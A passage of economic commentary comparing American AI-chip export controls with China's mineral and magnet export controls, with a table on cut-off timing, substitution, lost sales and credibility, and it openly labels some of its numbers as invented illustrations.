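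These numbers are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. Most American chip controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI whatever Beijing does, so China can't expect concessions to bring much relief. China's mineral controls come with demands that Washington can meet, although slow licensing after each deal makes Beijing's promises less valuable.

| | American chips | Chinese minerals and magnets |
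|---|---|---|
| When a cut-off hurts | Over months or years, as rivals expand | Within weeks, once stocks run out |
| Time to substitute | Many years for the best chips | About 3 years for magnets; longer for some metals |
| Sales the sender loses | $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026 | Roughly $350 million a year for magnets |
| Credibility | High for denial, low for promises of relief | High for threats, doubtful for full delivery |

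The magnet figure assumes 7,000 tonnes a year at $50 a kilogram. Nvidia can absorb its loss, and China loses so little money on magnets that the lost revenue hardly restrains it. The larger risk for China is that its customers will find other suppliers, as Japan partly did after 2010. Reuters reported that yttrium prices in Europe rose more than fortyfold during 2025. Prices that high make new refineries outside China profitable if investors expect the prices to last.

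China's threat is stronger at present, but the United States can probably end its dependence on Chinese magnets sooner than China can end its dependence on American AI chips. Magnet technology changes much more slowly, so it is easier to catch up. Beijing therefore has a reason to use its leverage before American and allied magnet factories open, and Washington has a reason to avoid a full confrontation until they do.
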